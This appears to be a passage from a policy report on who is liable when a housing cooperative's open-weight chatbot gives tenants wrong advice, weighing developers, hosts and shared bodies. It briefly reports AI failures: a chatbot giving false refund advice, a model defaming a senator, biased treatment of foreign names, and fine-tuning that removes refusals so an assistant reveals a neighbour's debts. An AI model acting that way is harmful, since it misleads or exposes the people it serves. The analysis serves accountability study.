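The closest decided case comes from Canada, whose negligence law has the same English roots. Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot when it told him he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind courts in Ohio or Leeds, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic to a landlord that blamed its own software.

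In England, the tenant would probably rely on a 1963 ruling, Hedley Byrne v Heller, which allows claims for financial loss when someone takes responsibility for advice and another person reasonably relies on it. The cooperative built its assistant for tenants to rely on for this kind of question. The cooperative would reply that the page carried a warning. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can limit its liability to a consumer for financial loss only if the term is fair, and a line in small print under a confidently worded answer may not be.

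She might not need to sue, because in both countries she could use the answer as a defence if the cooperative tried to evict her. This defence, called estoppel, stops people from going back on a clear statement that someone has relied on, if doing so would be unjust. One of the best-known English cases, High Trees in 1947, was about a landlord who had agreed to accept less rent. Estoppel would probably only give her more time to pay, and she would still owe the money.

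| Defendant | Tenant in Ohio | Tenant in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Good chance, for negligent misrepresentation or under her tenancy agreement | Good chance, for negligent advice or under her tenancy agreement |
| Volunteer who fine-tuned the model | Possible, but the Volunteer Protection Act may bar the claim | Possible, but there is little reason to sue him if the cooperative can pay |
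| Developer | Very unlikely for purely financial loss | Very unlikely for purely financial loss |
| Company renting out the server | Almost none | Almost none |

Britain has no equivalent of the American Act for volunteers. The Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 only requires courts in England and Wales to consider whether someone was acting for the benefit of society. Members of an unincorporated British volunteer group are more exposed to liability than they may realise, because the tenant would have to sue them individually.

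The sums would usually be small. The tenant could claim the court fees and late charges that the wrong answer caused, but not the rent itself, which she owed anyway. In England most claims of up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, where the loser rarely has to pay the winner's legal fees. The cooperative would probably save money by apologising, cancelling the late charges and agreeing a repayment plan in the first week.

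## How responsibility could be divided between developers, hosts and shared bodies

Under current law, a tenant who lost money through wrong advice can usually claim compensation from the cooperative but hardly ever from the developer. This is partly an accident of which laws apply to chatbots, and there are serious arguments for dividing responsibility differently. Those arguments begin with the older question of why it is so hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for a computer's mistakes.

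### Why each party looks to the next one

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She named four barriers to it, the best known being the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning. She drew her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When it takes a combination of faults in the weights, the fine-tuning data and the prompt to produce a bad answer, each contributor can truthfully say that their own part was not enough to cause it.

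The other barriers have all appeared in real cases. People treat bugs as unavoidable, as Google did when Gemma defamed a senator. They blame the computer, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Suppliers use their terms to escape liability for what they supply, roughly as the indemnity in Apertus's 2025 policy did.

Engineers often sincerely believe that responsibility belongs to someone else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One person near the start of the chain compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines, who can't stop a customer from making gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who had assembled a translation demo from other people's components, did not take full responsibility for those components and thought final responsibility lay with the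 client who deployed the result. Further down, a technical lead who built virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modular software, which lets engineers work on one piece without knowing much about the rest. The sample was small, and interviews are better evidence of how people talk about their work than of how they do it. Some engineers did act on what they saw. One watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts, realised her software would record their breaks as idleness, and helped her team neglect the project until the client gave up.

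Widder and Nafus prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people start from the relationships they have instead of trying to foresee every use. One company in the study offered its software to anyone who gave an email address, and an employee liked this because the company could then write to its users. The Apertus developers now collect email addresses too, so they could easily warn hosts about a fault.

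Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of each party's view the accountability horizon. A party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. A cooperative that hosts a model knows its cloud company and the page it downloaded the model from. Even with a conscientious engineer, it may not know who quantised the file, and the developer may see only an increase in the download count.

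Cobbe and colleagues write mainly about AI that a company runs on its own computers and sells as a service. With a downloaded model, the host can inspect and change more, while the developer sees less. Several organisations in a chain may also each add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used software to read more than 13,000 public documents and found links between about 9,700 organisations. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not find private deals, so it would almost certainly miss a housing cooperative that had downloaded a model without publicising it.

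### The case for holding developers responsible

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a fault in the original weights, that is usually the developer. If the developer would need 400 hours to find and remove a bias before release, and each host would need 10 hours to find it and work around it, having the developer fix it takes less time in total once there are more than 40 hosts. With 1,000 hosts, it saves 9,600 hours. It also protects the tenants of groups that would never have looked for the bias.

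Some precautions work only if the developer takes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as among the most durable defences, because nobody can restore an ability that the model never learned. A fix issued after release helps only the hosts that choose to install it.

Developers also tend to have more money. Cooper and colleagues note that societies sometimes hold a party accountable because it is wealthy or can explain what happened, even if it did not directly cause the harm. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, mentions that the problem of many hands has already led people to argue for strict liability. Under that rule, the tenant would not have to find out which of a company's engineers had been careless.

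Developers can't see or stop what people do with the weights. They can forbid some uses in a licence, though this may achieve little. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. It seems unfair to hold developers responsible for a host's rulebook they have never read.

Supporters can reply that a developer can foresee that someone will fine-tune the model on old letters without knowing about a particular cooperative. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a range of altered versions before release, since people are bound to make them. This is a good answer for faults that are present at release or that ordinary fine-tuning predictably brings out, but a poor one for a false statement that a volunteer typed into the prompt.

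The argument about money also doesn't apply equally to all developers. In May 2025, people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month and the institute AI2's OLMo 2-7B about 29,000 times, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). Meta could pay many claims. A university or small institute that gives its model away can't raise prices to cover them, and might stop publishing. Unlimited liability for every developer could therefore leave small hosts dependent on a few rich companies, which many of them wanted to avoid.

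### The case for holding hosts responsible

The cooperative decided to have an assistant, to let it discuss eviction, and to keep it running. If its members claim the right to choose the assistant's values, they can't easily disown the results. A host can also switch the assistant off, and it knows things no developer could, such as which tenants are vulnerable and what is in this year's rulebook.

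*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system takes on responsibility for its output. The same reasoning applies to a landlord that uses a chatbot, although a tax authority can afford to hire people who understand the system.

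Small groups often have no means of meeting the duties placed on them, and this may drive them out. The administrator of the cycling forum LFGSS announced its closure before anyone had tried to enforce the Online Safety Act against it. Other groups may stay and falsely claim to comply. Cobbe and colleagues warned that, under an early draft of the AI Act, a business with no way to check how a supplier had trained a model might claim to have checked anyway, while the supplier, who did know, had no duty at all.

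Reed and colleagues give three reasons a user may not know about a risk. The supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or it may appear only when several parties' work is combined. They add that liability can reward ignorance, since an organisation that monitors its system carefully creates evidence against itself. A cooperative that ran the 110-question test and launched despite a bad result would be more exposed to liability than one that never tested. A rule for hosts should therefore treat failure to test as a fault in itself, and give credit to those who test and act on the results.

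Defenders of host responsibility can also scale the duties down for small groups. They could excuse a group with three volunteers from documenting the original training, but still expect it to name a contact, answer complaints, test the model on the questions that matter most and know how to turn it off. A group that can't manage this could offer a search box for the rulebook instead. Some groups would stop hosting models under such a rule, which may be the right result when bad advice could lead people to lose their homes.

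### The case for dividing it

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI would stay primarily responsible, but its suppliers would be responsible for the risks they shaped. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would extend duties to major AI suppliers like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to distrust it. Reed and colleagues have banks and online platforms in mind, so applying the proposal to a cooperative goes somewhat beyond its intended use.

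Reed and colleagues cite an argument that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. The developer of an open-weight model has both only until release, when control passes to hosts who lack the developer's knowledge. This is a reason to judge developers mainly by what they did before release and hosts by what they did afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly advises policymakers to consider how a developer releases a system when deciding who should deal with its harms. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still correct it for everyone, so it should keep more of the responsibility.

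When everyone shares a duty, no one may carry it out. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how divided control and poor records create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that responsibility is diluted in the same way within single organisations. The board, the administrator and three volunteers could each assume that one of the others had tested the eviction questions.

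Suppose a wrong answer costs a tenant €3,000 in fees and charges, and a court puts half the responsibility on the developer, 40% on the cooperative and 10% on the stranger who quantised the file. The three could share the cost in those proportions without the tenant having to split the claim between them.

| Rule | What the tenant can do | What the cooperative pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its share | Collect €1,200 from the cooperative, then look for a foreign developer and an anonymous stranger | €1,200 |
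| The cooperative pays first and recovers the rest | Collect €3,000 from the cooperative | €3,000, less whatever it recovers of the other €1,800 |

The arrangement in the bottom row is clearly better for the tenant, but it moves the risk of a missing developer to the cooperative. EU law already works in much the same way when two manufacturers are liable for one defective product. If the licence contained an indemnity like the one in Apertus's 2025 terms, the cooperative might recover nothing from the developer and have to bear the developer's share as well as its own. This approach therefore needs a rule that licences can't shift the cost of faults in the original weights onto small hosts. The cooperative would also need insurance.

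### What Concordia AI and Z.AI ask of each party

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026. This voluntary guidance mainly concerns models close to the frontier (the most capable models). Under the framework, models well below it need only simpler evaluation and self-governance by communities and industry. The cooperative's 8-billion-parameter model would presumably fall into that group.

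| Party | What Tse and colleagues ask | What remains unclear for a small host |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter the training data, test what people could make the model do by altering it, release risky models in stages or not at all, and publish documentation | Whether the developer owes anything to a host whose harmless fine-tuning weakened the model |
| Modifier, host and deployer | Set up internal governance suited to their role | What that means for three volunteers |
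| Model repository | Make documentation and test results easy to find, and help with access controls | How it would check on a model that runs on someone else's server |

For each release, developers should judge whether the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, tolerable with restrictions, or too high to publish the weights. Z.AI took the middle option with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Developers should handle models that could help with cyberattacks this way, but a staged release does little to prevent a model from giving bad advice about rent.

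Tse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes after release. They also list the loss of safety training through harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk, but do not decide who should repair it. This second gap matters more for community groups, because hardly any of them will modify a model to hurt people, but many will weaken its safety training by mistake.

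Tse and colleagues suggest that repositories and deployers check who their users are and monitor what they do, because the developer can no longer watch how people use the model. This monitoring could cause trouble for the cooperative, which took its assistant off commercial servers partly so that nobody would watch tenants ask about debt.

### What small hosts could share

Many objections to host responsibility are about the hosts' small size. A group of 300 people can't employ a security engineer, but 20 such groups together might. People have long proposed similar ideas in response to the problem of many hands. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility in safety-critical AI, reports a proposal by the political theorist Dennis Thompson to create additional oversight bodies and give different bodies conflicting responsibilities.

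A public inference utility would run models for everyone, as a water company supplies water. Tan and colleagues argue that free weights are of little use to people without the computers and staff to run them, and want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. Tan and Vincent both belong to the Public AI Network, so they are advocates for the idea. They are right that training gets most of the money, while small hosts mostly struggle with the work that comes after it.

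Cooperative infrastructure would belong to the groups that use it. At the price mySociety paid, running one rented GPU all month costs about $580. Suppose 20 housing cooperatives with 300 members each rent two GPUs and pay a half-time engineer $4,000 a month. The total would be about $5,160 a month, or $258 per cooperative and 86 cents per member. The engineer could install updates when a volunteer is on holiday. But one break-in could expose the debts of tenants in all 20 cooperatives, so each group's logs should have separate encryption keys.

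A shared safety team would test popular models and their derivatives, maintain example refusals for people who fine-tune models to include in their training data, and report faults to developers. Developers might respond to a body representing 200 hosts even if they ignore emails from individual volunteers. The team should be separate from whoever runs the servers, as Thompson advises, because engineers who test their own work have a reason to pass it.

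Joint insurance would help a host that has to pay a tenant before it can recover anything from others. If 200 cooperatives each have a 2% chance a year of facing a €10,000 claim, together they should expect four claims a year, totalling €40,000, or €200 per cooperative before running costs. If the claims are independent, they should exceed eight in only about one year in 50.

Claims may not be independent. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model can cause failures in many places at once. If half the cooperatives run the same weights and one fault misleads a tenant in each, the fund will face 100 claims totalling €1 million, 25 times the usual amount. It would have to limit how many members use the same model, hold large reserves or buy cover from a bigger insurer. Such cover might be hard to find, since American insurers have introduced new exclusions for generative AI.

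### Who would pay

Fees would suit the server and the insurance, because their providers can exclude groups that haven't paid. They would suit the safety team less well, because any group could read its published list of faulty models without paying, and many would. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses, which ship owners once financed through compulsory dues, but it is hard to imagine who would collect dues from people who download a free file.

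The remaining possible funders are governments, charitable foundations and developers. Relying on grants is risky, as IFTAS found. Developers have the strongest reason to contribute if they are the ones who can prevent harm most cheaply, and a few hundred thousand euros a year would be a small expense for the largest. But a team that depended on their money might hesitate to publish bad results. Several developers could instead pay into a fund that somebody else controls. Their contributions would be fixed, so that no single company could withdraw its money in protest.

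Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public technology projects are often inefficient and that private interests may capture them, but reply that well-run institutions such as the physics laboratory CERN have avoided these problems. CERN is a good example of countries sharing expensive equipment. But a chatbot answers citizens' questions about politics and housing, so a government that funds one has more reason to care what it says.

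### Whether a shared body would end up choosing the values

Groups that left a big company's chatbot to escape its values might find they had swapped one distant authority for another. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on who holds power over open AI. It describes how those who control computers and development tools can set everybody's defaults, and how whoever decides on a model's design and release builds values into it. Both points would apply to a utility that 200 cooperatives used, especially if most of them never changed its settings. Public AI already sets one national prompt for all its Swiss users.

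It is technically possible for cooperatives to share a server while giving their models different values. The server can hold one copy of the original weights and apply a different LoRA file and system prompt to each cooperative's questions. Each cooperative could write its own constitution, while the shared engineer looked after security.

The centre would still make some choices, such as which original model to run and what the safety team counts as harmful. The former prisoners in the Second Life Project wanted to ask questions they could not safely ask a parole officer. A safety team might treat some of these as requests for help breaking the law and advise every member to block them. The advice would probably be well meant, but following it would defeat the group's purpose in building a chatbot.

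Member groups could limit this by agreeing on a short list of things the shared body may block without asking them, such as sexual images of children or help with weapons. For everything else, the safety team would publish its findings and let each group decide. A group should also be able to leave with its prompt, LoRA file and logs. Being able to leave is a weak protection if a group has nowhere else to go, so two modest utilities would be safer than one large one.

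### Four failures at the housing cooperative

The competing views matter most where they lead to different results. In the table, "divided" refers to Reed and colleagues' four criteria.

| Failure | If developers come first | If hosts come first | If responsibility is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights make the assistant harsher towards tenants with foreign names | Developer | Cooperative | Mostly the developer, until the cooperative finds out |
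| Fine-tuning removes refusals, and the assistant helps someone find out a neighbour's debts | Developer, for releasing a model that loses them so easily | Cooperative | Mostly the cooperative, with a duty on the developer to warn and help |
| Members vote that the assistant must never mention outside legal help, and a tenant misses a court deadline | No convincing answer | Cooperative | Cooperative |
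| Nobody installs a security update, and a thief copies the chat logs | No convincing answer | Cooperative | Cooperative, or a shared body if it had agreed to install updates |

The bias is the best case for holding developers responsible, because the developer chose the data, could have tested the model with thousands of names, and could have prevented the problem for every host. The cooperative has a smaller share of the responsibility. In an afternoon, it could ask the assistant ten questions about late rent twice, changing only the name, and compare the answers. If they differed, it could remove names before questions reached the model. If the cooperative changes nothing after a tenant has complained, that is its own decision, regardless of who trained the model.

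The volunteer made the change that caused the lost refusals, and only he has the altered copy to test. He probably didn't know that training on harmless letters could have this effect. The developer almost certainly did, since researchers have been publishing on it since 2023. If the developer publishes a clear warning, along with example refusals and a test for modifiers to use, and the cooperative ignores them, most of the blame shifts to the cooperative. If the developer provides none of these, it should bear a substantial share of the blame.

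The cooperative is responsible for the vote. A developer could prevent such a failure only by training the model to overrule its hosts, which would defeat the purpose of letting communities choose. Members may have had an understandable motive, perhaps wanting to settle disputes among neighbours, but the rule kept a tenant from help she needed, and a majority can't consent to that on her behalf. The board should answer for the rule because it adopted the result of the vote and could have refused. The volunteer who put the rule in the prompt had some duty to object, though much less than the people with the authority to reject it.

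The missed security update was unrelated to the model's values or training. The software's makers had published a fix, but the cooperative's only technician was away for three weeks. The board is mostly to blame, because it let the whole service depend on one unpaid person. A shared body would prevent this failure more reliably than the others, since a paid engineer can update 20 servers in little more time than one. If the cooperative had hired such a body to install updates, tenants could still complain to the cooperative, which would then recover the cost under its contract with that body.
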